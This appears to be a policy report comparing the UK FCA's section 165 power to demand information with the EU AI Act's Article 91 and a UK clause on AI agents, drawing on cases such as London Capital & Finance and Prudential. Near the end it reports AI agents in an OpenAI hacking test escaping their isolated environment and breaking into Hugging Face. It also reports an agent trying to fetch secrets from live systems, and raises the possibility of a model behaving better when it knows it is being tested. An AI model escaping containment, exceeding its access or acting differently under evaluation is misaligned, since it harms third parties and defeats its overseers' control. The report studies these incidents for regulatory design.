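A police officer carries out the search and can use reasonable force. According to the FCA's *ENFG App 1.7 Search and seizure powers* (2025), an FCA investigator can accompany the officer and take part under the officer's supervision. They can take documents or copies, and can require anyone on the premises to explain a document or say where it is. That last power may be the most useful one in a modern office, where the documents are on a server and the searchers need someone to explain them. If the server is in California, a British warrant for a London office may produce very little.

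### False answers and destroyed documents

A person commits an offence if they respond to a notice with information that is false or misleading in a material respect and they know this or are reckless about it, so an honest mistake is not an offence. Recklessness broadly means being aware that the information may be wrong and unreasonably taking the risk.

A manager who told the FCA that the chatbot had no known faults, after reading a report that listed six, would be straightforward to prosecute. A manager who had never asked the engineers would be harder to prosecute, because the prosecution would have to prove that the manager realised the answer might be untrue, and not asking is only weak evidence of that. Requiring a named manager to verify the answer helps because it makes it difficult to claim later that nobody had thought about whether it was true.

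A true answer can also be misleading. Suppose an AI developer tells the FCA that its model passed all forty of an insurer's tests, but leaves out that it failed thirty of them the first time. Whether this is an offence would depend on what the FCA had asked and whether the omission changed the meaning of the answer. A developer that truthfully answers a narrow question and volunteers nothing more commits no crime under section 177.

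A person commits a separate offence if they know or suspect that an investigation under Part XI is taking place or is likely, and they falsify, conceal, destroy or dispose of a document that they know or suspect is relevant. Letting someone else do so is also an offence. The person has a defence if they show that they had no intention of hiding the facts from the investigator.

A section 165 notice is not necessarily part of an investigation. If a bank employee deleted a chatbot report after a routine request from a supervisor, and had no reason to expect anything more serious, this offence under section 177 might not apply. That is a surprising gap in a power designed for ordinary supervision, although the bank could still be in contempt for failing to produce the report, and the FCA could fine it. An AI version could close the gap by making it an offence to destroy anything covered by a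 notice.

The FCA's best-known prosecution for destroying documents failed. The FCA was investigating Konstantin Vishnyak, who had worked in investment banking, for suspected insider dealing. It alleged that in 2018 he deleted WhatsApp from his phone after investigators had asked him to hand the phone over. A jury at Southwark Crown Court acquitted him in September 2020. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict is of little help in determining the scope of the offence. But the case illustrates how hard it is to prove, to the criminal standard, what somebody knew about messages that no longer exist.

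### What only authorised firms can lose

Authorised firms also owe the duty of openness under the FCA's Principle 11 and the PRA's Fundamental Rule 7. A firm can break these rules by keeping quiet about something important, even if it has received no section 165 notice and made no false statement.

The regulator can impose an unlimited fine on a firm for breaking the duty of openness. It can also fine an authorised firm for failing to comply with a section 165 notice, because that breaches a requirement under FSMA. It does not need a court's permission for either fine, although the firm can take the case to the Upper Tribunal.

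The insurance group Prudential received one of the largest fines of this kind in March 2013. In early 2010 it was planning to buy AIA, the Asian life insurance business of the American insurer AIG, for about $35.5 billion. The deal would have changed the whole group and required it to raise a great deal of new capital. Two weeks before the plan became public, the FSA's supervisors asked Prudential about its strategy in Asia and its plans to raise capital, and Prudential did not mention AIA. The FSA learned of the deal only after the media reported it.

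The FSA fined two companies in the group a total of £30 million: £16 million for the insurance company under Principle 11, and £14 million for the parent under a similar rule for companies listed in London. It also publicly criticised the chief executive, Tidjane Thiam. Prudential was reasonably worried about leaks to journalists, but that was a poor reason to keep the plan from its own regulator.

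After regulators found weaknesses in its controls against financial crime, Bank of Beirut's British subsidiary agreed to a list of improvements. It then repeatedly gave the regulators misleading information about its progress, including that it had finished work when it had not. In March 2015 the FCA fined the bank £2.1 million and stopped it from taking new customers from high-risk countries for 126 days. It also fined the former compliance officer £19,600 and the internal auditor £9,900.

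The restriction on new customers is a sanction between a fine and closure. At the extreme, the regulator can cancel a firm's permission if the firm no longer meets the conditions for holding it, which include that the firm can be effectively supervised. A firm that persistently refused to answer questions would have trouble showing that it met this condition.

Senior managers can also face personal consequences. Under rules introduced for banks in 2016 and later extended to most other firms, the regulators approve the people in the most senior jobs, and each of those people has a personal duty to disclose what the regulators would reasonably expect to know. Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, faced serious consequences over a letter he approved in 2019. The FCA had asked Barclays about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender, and the bank's letter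 in reply played down how close the two men were and how recently they had been in contact.

The FCA decided that Staley had acted recklessly in approving the letter, fined him £1.8 million and banned him from senior roles in financial services. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to about £1.1 million. Nobody had to prove contempt or a crime, and the FCA had not needed a section 165 notice to ask its question.

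### Which sanction does most to secure compliance?

Personal accountability probably does the most to encourage honest answers, at least in large firms. The Prudential fine was only a little over 1% of the group's operating profit of about £2.5 billion in 2012, and the shareholders paid it. A ban can end a manager's career, and it falls on the person who decides whether the letter to the regulator is candid. The threat of a ban also gives that person a reason to check what the engineers or the compliance staff have told them.

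Loss of permission is a more drastic threat, but it is more credible against a small firm than a large one. The FCA could close a small mortgage adviser without much disruption, but it would not close Barclays over a late answer, because millions of customers would suffer. A large bank has more reason to fear lesser measures, such as a restriction on new business or a refusal to approve a new director.

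Contempt and prosecution matter most when a firm or an individual has already decided not to cooperate. They are slow, and the regulator has to persuade a judge or a jury. The small number of cases is consistent with effective deterrence, but most compliance officers at banks probably worry far more about annoying the FCA than about court proceedings.

It is hard to be certain about this, because the public cases involve firms that failed to comply, and there is no public record of firms that considered hiding something and decided against it. Still, the sanctions that seem to matter most depend on the recipient having a regulatory permission it could lose and managers whom the regulator has approved, and a frontier AI developer needs neither in the UK.

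## Has the power told regulators what they needed to know?

Section 165 has worked well when the FCA wanted the same figures from many firms and knew which figures to ask for. The power did little for the customers of London Capital & Finance (LCF), an investment company that collapsed in January 2019. The FCA could have demanded LCF's records long before the collapse, and it already had enough information to be suspicious.

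### The misconduct survey

Until 2024 the FCA learned about bullying, sexual harassment and discrimination in financial firms from whistleblowers, press stories and the firms' own reports, and had no comprehensive figures. On 6 February 2024 it demanded figures from insurers and insurance intermediaries in the London market. The FCA's *Notice to provide information* (2024) cites section 165(1)(a) as its legal basis and sets a four-week deadline.

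Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes results of survey on non-financial misconduct* (2024) adds that wholesale banks and brokers, which mainly serve businesses and other financial firms, also received letters. According to the FCA's *Culture and non-financial misconduct survey findings*, the survey went to 1,028 firms in all, all of which were "required to respond".

The FCA asked how many incidents each firm had recorded in 2021, 2022 and 2023, how the firm had found out about them and what it had done in response. It wanted totals, without names or details of individual allegations. The FCA accepted that some firms would have to search their personnel files by hand, and told any firm that needed more time to say so immediately. It also reminded firms of the penalties for ignoring the notice.

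The FCA got answers from 984 firms, or 96%, including all 181 wholesale banks. It did not explain what happened to the other 44. A voluntary survey would probably have had a lower response rate, and the firms with the worst records would have had the most reason not to reply.

The table gives some of the main results. The total number of incidents comes from *FCA publishes the findings from its non-financial misconduct survey*, by the law firm Birketts, and the other results come from the FCA.

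| Result | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|
| Recorded incidents rose from 1,363 in 2021 to 2,347 in 2023 | Covid restrictions affected the early figures, and staff may have become more willing to complain |
| 41% of incidents were in the "other" category | Some firms included misuse of expenses, data breaches and poor performance |
| 68% of medium-sized wholesale brokers reported no incidents | Their staff may behave well, or may be afraid to complain |
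| Firms did not uphold 62% of discrimination complaints | The complaints may have been weak, or the firms may have investigated them badly |
| 38% of firms said their board received no regular information on misconduct | Some firms may be subsidiaries without a board of their own |

The FCA acknowledged most of these problems. It warned that a high number of incidents could reflect a healthy culture in which people speak up, and that a low number was not necessarily a good sign. The survey therefore couldn't show which firms treated staff badly.

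The answers could show the FCA where to ask next. For example, London market insurers were the only group in which five or more firms with at least 250 employees reported no incidents in three years. A supervisor could reasonably ask those firms how an employee would make a complaint. The FCA said it would concentrate on firms whose results differed most from their peers', and it needed comparable answers from nearly every firm to identify them.

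The survey covered only what firms had recorded. A firm that kept no records of harassment could truthfully report none.

### What the FCA knew about London Capital & Finance

LCF sold "mini-bonds", a way for ordinary savers to lend money to a company. It offered up to 8% interest a year and said it would lend their money to small businesses. When it failed, more than 11,000 people had invested about £237 million. The Treasury ordered an independent investigation, led by Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge.

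LCF was authorised first for some consumer credit business and later for corporate finance. But Gloster (2020) concluded in *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation* that LCF's issuing of its own bonds was not a regulated activity, although the courts were still considering the point. LCF mentioned its FCA authorisation in its advertising, and many investors told Gloster they would not have bought the bonds if the firm had not been authorised.

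By September 2018 the FCA had received a good deal of information about LCF:

- Financial returns: for the year to April 2017, LCF reported total revenue of £6,678,685 and revenue from regulated credit business of £0.
- Phone calls: one member of the public rang at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018, and asked in the first call why LCF had only £8 in the bank.
- An anonymous letter: in January 2017 someone alleged that LCF had raised £30 million and "lent" it to companies controlled by the people behind it.
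- Advertising: the FCA's own staff had taken up problems with LCF's promotions on six occasions, including a claim of "Protection 100%".
- A business plan: LCF wrote in September 2018 that its bonds were bringing in £10 million to £15 million a month.

Anyone who read these together would have wanted to know where the money was going. Under section 165 the FCA could have demanded the loan agreements, the bank statements and whatever LCF knew about who owned the borrowers. The bonds were unregulated, but that should not have prevented this. The FCA supervises authorised firms, and Gloster points out that a firm must be fit and proper and have a suitable business model, which the FCA can judge only by looking at the whole business.

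The FCA used section 165 against LCF on 10 December 2018, during an unannounced visit to its offices. It demanded copies of the company's promotions, its agreements with marketing agents and details of what it had paid them, including commission. These were the right things to ask for, because LCF had been paying very high commission to a company called Surge. In January 2017, LCF had given the FCA a document suggesting that raising money cost it about 25.5%. The official who read it accepted LCF's explanation that it passed the cost on to borrowers, and so missed a chance to discover the commission almost two years earlier.

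### Why the FCA didn't act sooner

Many staff thought the bonds were outside the FCA's "perimeter", the boundary of what it regulates. The official considering LCF's application for wider permissions received a copy of the anonymous letter but did not look into it, and later told Gloster that fraud would be "principally a matter for the police". The supervisors contacted the police, but then closed the case because they believed the letter was about a different company.

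In July 2018 another supervisor dismissed a caller's allegations on the grounds that they concerned unregulated activities and were "within risk tolerance". Senior managers knew that the FCA could look beyond the perimeter, and an internal paper had said so in 2013. Gloster blamed them for not making this clear to the staff who dealt with LCF.

Staff also lacked the training to understand LCF's accounts. The official handling the application had no accountancy qualification and had learned to read accounts mainly on the job. Even so, the official noticed in December 2016 that LCF had to repay about £2.6 million of bonds within a year but expected only about £0.6 million back from its borrowers.

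The official asked how LCF would make up the difference. LCF replied that if bondholders did not reinvest, it could ask the borrowers to repay their loans. That would work only if the borrowers had the money, but the official accepted the answer. The FCA approved the application in June 2017. It would probably have received the same answer if it had put the question in a section 165 notice.

Nobody seems to have considered some of the other information. In January 2018 the FCA changed its systems so that a return showing no regulated income would trigger an automatic alert. This produced so many alerts that the FCA changed the process again, and it closed the alert for LCF's August 2018 return without reviewing it.

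Gloster concluded that supervisors might have missed the danger even if they had examined LCF's accounts. The two people who finally spotted it in the autumn of 2018 had more relevant experience. One was a qualified accountant in the team that deals with stock market listings. The other had held a law enforcement accreditation in a previous job, and "stumbled across" LCF in a report about another firm.

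The FCA objected that it could not afford to train every employee in financial analysis, and that Gloster's team had needed a forensic accountant to find the problems. She replied that her team had found several warning signs before hiring the accountant to confirm them. The FCA official could similarly have asked one of the FCA's specialists for help.

Her reply is convincing for LCF, where the warnings were numerous and blunt. It is less convincing as a judgment on the FCA's workload, because the FCA had taken over regulation of about 50,000 consumer credit firms in 2014 and Gloster did not consider whether its overall priorities were sensible. The pattern is also easier to see in a single firm's file after the firm has collapsed. The FCA's *Independent investigation London Capital & Finance* confirms that the regulator accepted all nine recommendations she addressed to it, including better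 training and a single computer system to flag warning signs.

### Three causes of failure

A regulator can fail to learn something important because it has no power to ask, because it doesn't know what to ask, or because it doesn't understand the answer. Legislation on information powers mostly helps with the first problem.

AISI had no power to compel Anthropic when it declined to submit Mythos 5.1. The FCA did have power over LCF, which as an authorised firm had to answer any section 165 notice, so a lack of power was not the main problem in that case. The FCA might have had more trouble questioning the companies that borrowed from LCF, because they may not have belonged to LCF's group. But LCF should have had its own copies of the loan agreements, and the FCA could have appointed investigators if it needed to go further.

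Not knowing what to ask is harder to fix, because a regulator can't specify a document that it doesn't know might exist. Suppose an AI developer finds that its model behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested. A regulator that has never considered this possibility will ask for the test results, receive excellent scores and be satisfied. It could also ask the developer what had surprised its researchers, but a request that vague would be hard to enforce.

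Regulators often need tips from outsiders to ask the right question. The FCA had many tips about LCF, and the anonymous letter almost spelled out the question of whether the people running LCF also controlled the companies it lent to.

The FCA's failure to understand the answers did the most damage in LCF's case. It had the zero on the return, the mismatch between the bonds and the loans, and the 25.5% cost of funds, but did not see what they meant together. A stronger power to demand information would not have helped and could have made matters worse by giving the FCA more to read, as the unread alert suggests. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it received thousands of pages of test results and had no technical staff to read them.

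The misconduct survey avoided most of these problems because the FCA had a clear legal power and asked for simple counts on a familiar subject. The hazards of a new AI model are much less familiar, so the survey is probably a better guide to counting known types of AI incident than to discovering new ones.

### The cost of asking

If each of the 1,028 firms in the misconduct survey had spent just three working days answering it, the total would have been more than 3,000 days. The first comprehensive figures on the subject might justify that time, but it would be wasted if the FCA then ignored them.

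Since 2025 the FCA has promised to ask firms for less information. In April of that year it proposed to drop three regular returns, and it linked the plan to its reply to the Prime Minister's letter about growth. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said that "we should challenge ourselves on whether what we're asking for is needed".

*FCA removes reporting and notification requirements* (Wiles, 2025) reports that respondents overwhelmingly supported the proposals and said they would reduce the burden of compliance. This support is unsurprising, and it concerns standard forms, so it reveals little about how firms regard section 165 notices.

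The FCA has since made further cuts, which it says will help 36,000 firms. Firms must still report disciplinary action against certain staff, but under one of these cuts, a firm with nothing to report no longer has to file a form saying so. This will save a lot of pointless paperwork, but the FCA will find it harder to distinguish a firm that disciplined nobody from one that forgot to report.

The FCA has also been more cautious about new returns. It removed 28% of the questions it had first proposed for a new consumer credit return, and paused work on replacing the remaining returns because of the burden on firms.

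The overall reduction so far is modest. According to the FCA's *Theme 3*, a page of statistics on its data collection, the total number of data requests fell by 11.2% in 2025/26. Most of that drop came from an 8.1% fall in the number of firms submitting returns. The average firm received 15.8 requests, down about 3% from 16.3 the year before.

These figures cover data requests in general. The FCA doesn't give a separate figure there for section 165 notices, so the figures don't show how often it uses the power or whether it is using it less. The FCA does say that it checks internally whether one-off requests, which it makes when looking into a new problem in a market, are proportionate.

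The FCA sometimes turns a one-off request into a regular return. In the previous year's edition of *Theme 3*, it said it would stop some repeated requests, including those to consumer credit lenders, because new returns would replace them. It also noted that one such return has fewer questions than the earlier survey on firms' financial resilience. This seems a sensible way to use section 165, because the regulator can test questions in a notice and keep only those with useful answers in the regular return.

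LCF's returns show why it is hard to decide what to cut. The form on which it reported no regulated revenue was the kind of routine paperwork that firms complain about, and it didn't help investors because the FCA failed to act on it. The FCA could reasonably drop a form like that and rely on section 165 when something looks wrong, but it would then need another way to notice that a firm was earning millions of pounds from a business the FCA had never examined.

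## How do newer information powers over AI compare?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 91 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand information from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, whether or not they have any connection to finance. The Commission first used this power within a month. The UK's nearest equivalent is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill about incidents in which people lose control of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own). The clause leaves most of the detail to later regulations, and people disagree about whether it could apply to foreign developers.

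### Whom can the Commission ask, and about what?

The European Commission's *Article 91*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lets the Commission request information from the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, broadly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. An American or Chinese developer therefore qualifies if it sells in Europe. Unlike section 165, Article 91 has no list of connected persons, so the Commission apparently couldn't use it to question a developer's cloud supplier or a former employee.

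Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested their models, and the Commission can request it. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks and keep track of serious incidents. The Commission can also demand "any additional information" necessary to assess whether a provider complies with the Act.

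A regulator using section 165 will struggle to ask for records if it doesn't know which ones a company keeps. The Commission avoids this problem because it knows that a provider of an advanced model should have a risk assessment. If the provider never carried one out, it has already broken the law.

In competition cases, the EU courts have read "necessary" generously, asking whether the Commission could reasonably suppose that the information would help its inquiry. If they do so here, the word may not be much stricter than "reasonably required", and the limit on the Commission's purpose will matter more. The FCA can ask ten banks about overdraft charges to help it decide whether to write a new rule, but the Commission could not normally ask ten developers how much they spend on safety research to help it decide whether to propose a new law, since the answers wouldn't help it check compliance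 with the existing one.

The Commission can also request information for the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who warn the Commission about serious risks from AI models. The panel must justify its request, and access must be "necessary and proportionate" for its tasks. The PRA can similarly use section 165 to collect information for the Bank of England's work on financial stability.

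### What must a request say?

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A section 165 notice need not state its purpose. The EU requirement could matter in court. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a demand for information because the Commission had explained its reasons too vaguely.

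The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends a request, but the provider has no right to one. The dialogue could serve much the same purpose as the FCA's draft requests, because a developer could explain which records it has and how long they would take to collect. The Commission says that the AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with providers during the year before its enforcement powers began.

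Article 91 does not set a minimum period for answering or require it to be reasonable. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules the European Commission adopted on 20 July, partly fills this gap. When setting a deadline, the Commission must consider all the interests concerned, including the recipient's right to be heard and the need to move the investigation along. It can extend the deadline if the provider asks before it passes and gives good reasons, but it must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

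The FCA's policy of requiring "compelling reasons" for an extension sounds harsher than Article 91, although the two may work similarly in practice. Article 91 has no equivalent to the FCA officer who can demand documents "without delay".

The procedural rules are more specific about delivery, and normally require providers to send documents electronically with a secure signature. If a file doesn't open or contains a virus, the Commission can treat it as not received, though it must tell the sender and allow time to correct the problem.

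### Fines instead of contempt

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

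The Commission's power to fine developers for incomplete answers is broader than the FSMA offence of giving false information, which requires knowledge or recklessness. The Commission could fine a developer that carelessly left three incidents out of a list of twenty. The FCA could not prosecute an insurer's supplier for the same careless omission, although the supplier might be in contempt for failing to comply fully with the notice.

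The Commission can fine a provider without first persuading a judge. Before doing so, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but a new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases.

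A fine may still be a poor way to get an urgent answer. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally build up for each day of delay, but the paragraph that gives the Commission its powers lists only fines. A rich developer could choose to pay once rather than disclose something disastrous.

The Article 101 fines also apply only to the company, so a person who signed an AI developer's misleading reply to the European Commission would not face an individual penalty under the article. By contrast, Jes Staley lost his career in British finance over a misleading letter from Barclays. Lawyers may send the reply to the Commission on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for its contents.

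### Trade secrets and legal advice

Article 91 of the AI Act contains no exemption for trade secrets. Instead, Article 78 requires the Commission and others applying the Act to protect the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* sets out. FSMA takes much the same approach.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies in practice, because they can often obstruct access just by asserting confidentiality, while authorities must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary". Companies could well do this when outsiders want to see the material, but the criticism is less convincing for a request under Article 91, which says that the provider "shall supply the information requested". A developer that refused because its safety tests were secret would risk a fine.

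The 2026 procedural rules also make confidentiality claims harder to abuse once the European Commission has opened formal proceedings. The Commission can require a company to justify its claim for each document, or part of a document, and to supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company does not do this in time, the Commission can treat the material as not confidential.

Article 91 may protect developers' legal advice less than FSMA does. FSMA expressly protects privileged communications, but Article 91 does not mention them. In competition cases, the EU courts have protected advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but not advice from a company's own lawyers. If they applied the same rule to AI, a developer in San Francisco might have to hand over an email from its in-house lawyer that the FCA could not demand.

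### Getting into the model

Section 165 would probably not cover a working copy of a model. Article 92 of the AI Act addresses this separately, allowing the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under its procedural rules, the European Commission can ask for the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) when an evaluation requires it, and can use any level of access that the provider gives its own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing, which makes it harder for the provider to study the test and prepare its model for the next one. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as ignoring a request for information.

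When appointing experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous twelve months. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators it had chosen. An evaluator with such an agreement might struggle to qualify as independent under this rule.

The Commission can therefore ask for a developer's test results and, if it doesn't trust them, rerun the tests. The FCA has no comparable express right to run an AI developer's model.

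### The requests of August 2026

Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

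One group of requests concerned safety. According to Mondaq, the Commission asked about security, external testing, and how providers monitor their models after release. The other group concerned copyright and training data, and went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined the AI Office's informal dialogues. These copyright requests are probably the best evidence so far of what a binding power adds, because they went to companies that had not taken part voluntarily.

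Accounts differ on how many companies received questions. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about twenty received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that the copyright group alone had more than 30. Virkkunen's figures are closer to the Commission's 1 September total of more than 30, reported in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

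The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. She also said that the Commission had enclosed guidance on how to conduct outside evaluations, because advanced models had become so hard to assess. The Commission therefore used the requests to set out what it expected of companies as well as to ask what they had done.

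The full questions, deadlines and replies do not seem to be public, so it is impossible to tell how many companies answered on time or whether the Commission learned anything new. The Commission was already "in close contact" with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents, so it may have had much of the safety information before it asked. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before possible formal investigations. By that standard, they will be useful if they help the Commission decide which companies to investigate.

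### The UK clause on AI agents

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the UK's 2018 rules on protecting essential services from cyber attacks. The bill had no clause on AI agents at that point. Ministers proposed one on 19 October 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and the House of Lords agreed to it a week later.

Miller explains in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes broader powers to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that don't comply.

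Both descriptions could be right, because the clause allows ministers to set the details later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. The regulations will presumably have to specify what a notice must contain, how long the recipient has to respond and what happens if it refuses. Until then, the clause cannot be compared with section 165 on most of these points.

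The 2018 rules give some idea of what ministers might choose. They already let a regulator demand information that it "reasonably requires" from an operator of an essential service, but the regulator must give reasons in the notice. A power modelled on these rules would combine section 165's test with the EU's duty to explain the request.

The powers would apply to "regulated persons", and Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* lists the main organisations that the Bill regulates:

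- operators of essential services in health, energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure;
- online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services;
- medium and large companies that manage other organisations' IT;
- data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner;
- companies that remotely control large numbers of household appliances;
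- suppliers that a regulator has designated as critical.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations, and the agent gets into the patient records and deletes some of them. The hospital is a regulated person, so it might have to explain what it told the agent to do and when its staff noticed the deletions. But the developer is more likely to know why the agent ignored its instructions and whether it did something similar in testing. If the developer is not a regulated person, the regulator will have the same problem the FCA has when it asks a bank about its supplier's model.

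The clause also applies only after an incident has happened. Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors AI agents, objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had". One of HelmGuard's agents tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but HelmGuard's defences stopped it. Miller says companies could choose whether to report such a near miss under the Bill, if anyone reported it at all.

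His company might benefit from stricter monitoring rules, but the objection is good. The FCA can use section 165 to ask a bank about its near misses before anybody suffers harm, and the Commission can likewise ask a developer about its monitoring before an accident happens.

The government also proposed to limit overseas information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. FSMA is less restrictive, since the FCA can disclose material for a criminal investigation anywhere in the world. The limit would reassure an American developer worried about information reaching the Chinese government, but it would still allow sharing with the US government, which is a Five Eyes member.

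### Could the clause reach foreign developers?

Smith argues that the clause could let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. In her example, an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, which brings the developer under the Bill as a critical supplier. The government describes the clause as a narrow measure for operators of essential and digital services.

Smith's route is possible, but it takes several steps. A UK government factsheet on the Bill says designation is for the "most important suppliers" to essential and digital services. According to Mondaq, disruption to the supplier must also be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in the UK. A developer whose model balanced the electricity grid might qualify, but one whose model helps engineers at a power company write reports would not.

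Smith also says that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could be a critical supplier. This is harder to accept because, if the power company downloaded the model from a public website, it is doubtful that the developer supplies the company with anything, and the developer may not know it exists. The same problem arises when an insurer gets a model through a cloud company.

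Even before the AI clause, peers were unsure how far the UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reached. Parliament's papers on the Bill include an amendment from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones that would have added "an AI product or service" to the definition of a relevant digital service. They tabled it to find out whether the definition already covered generative AI models. In July 2026, Westminster Brief reported the government's general view of the existing rules as "We regulate only where we must".

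The narrow reading seems more likely for a company that only develops models, such as Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon differ because they run cloud services, which the rules already cover. OpenAI or Anthropic could also fall under the Bill by operating a large enough data centre in the UK. The regulations would still determine whether a regulator could then ask about their models or only about the data centre.

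Smith worries more broadly that regulation will delay British access to new models. She cites research finding that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The UK had no law aimed at frontier models at the time, so the UK delays presumably came from other rules or commercial decisions. They are weak evidence of what an information power would do.

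### Has the clause become law?

MPs debated the Bill on 24 November 2026. According to Miller, when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the AI clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her. That answer is worrying because people were already disputing the clause's scope.

It is unclear whether the Commons accepted the clause as the Lords had agreed it, or whether the Bill has since received royal assent, which requires both Houses to agree on the same text. Miller still called it a bill after the debate. Even if it has become law, regulators probably cannot demand much under the clause until ministers make the regulations.

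Some peers wanted to go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, while Lord Birt wanted a single cyber regulator with a wider remit. The government opposed a single regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed AISI's lack of statutory powers as a gap on 18 November, so Tarassenko's amendments probably failed.

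### The three powers compared

| Feature | Section 165 | Article 91 | UK clause on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Financial firms, people connected with them and some suppliers | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Regulated persons; reach to AI developers disputed |
| Test | Reasonably required for functions under FSMA | Necessary for assessing compliance, or for the scientific panel's tasks | Incident caused by loss of oversight or control; further conditions left to regulations |
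| Contents of notice | Material, place and deadline | Legal basis, purpose, material, deadline and fines | Left to regulations |
| Deadline | Reasonable period, or "without delay" to an authorised officer | Set by the Commission, which can extend it | Left to regulations |
| Sanction | Contempt; prosecution for false answers; regulatory fines on authorised firms | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Sanctions possible; details left to regulations |
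| Confidentiality | No exemption for trade secrets; unlawful disclosure by the regulator is a crime | No exemption for trade secrets; the Commission must protect them | Proposed limits on sharing abroad; other details unsettled |
| Status | In force | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Agreed by the Lords; unclear whether it is law |

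## Which features would transfer to frontier AI developers?

Seven features of section 165 could work for frontier AI developers with modest changes: the written notice, the objective test, the flexible deadline, verification, reach across a corporate group, penalties for false answers, and confidentiality. The regulator's functions would matter more than any of these, because they determine what information it may demand.

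In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as a combination of strong powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it, a method he traces to bank supervision. Section 165 provides only the information-gathering powers. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a forum post that builds on Wills's work, finds finance a more illuminating comparison for AI than nuclear power.

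### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident mainly involved a research model that the company used only internally.

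OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the main attack to 8–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

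OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. It also gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, which published a 91-page analysis the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7–13 July, although the activities that led to the attack began in May. OpenAI's own report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

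### A written notice that names the material

A written notice lets the regulator, rather than the company, choose the subject and dates of a disclosure, and it requires the company to explain anything it leaves out. OpenAI did not reply when Forlini asked about the missing prompt. If a regulator had listed the prompt in a notice, OpenAI would have broken the law by staying silent.

A written notice also protects the developer, because the developer's lawyers can use it to show engineers exactly what to collect and to show a judge which requirements they object to.

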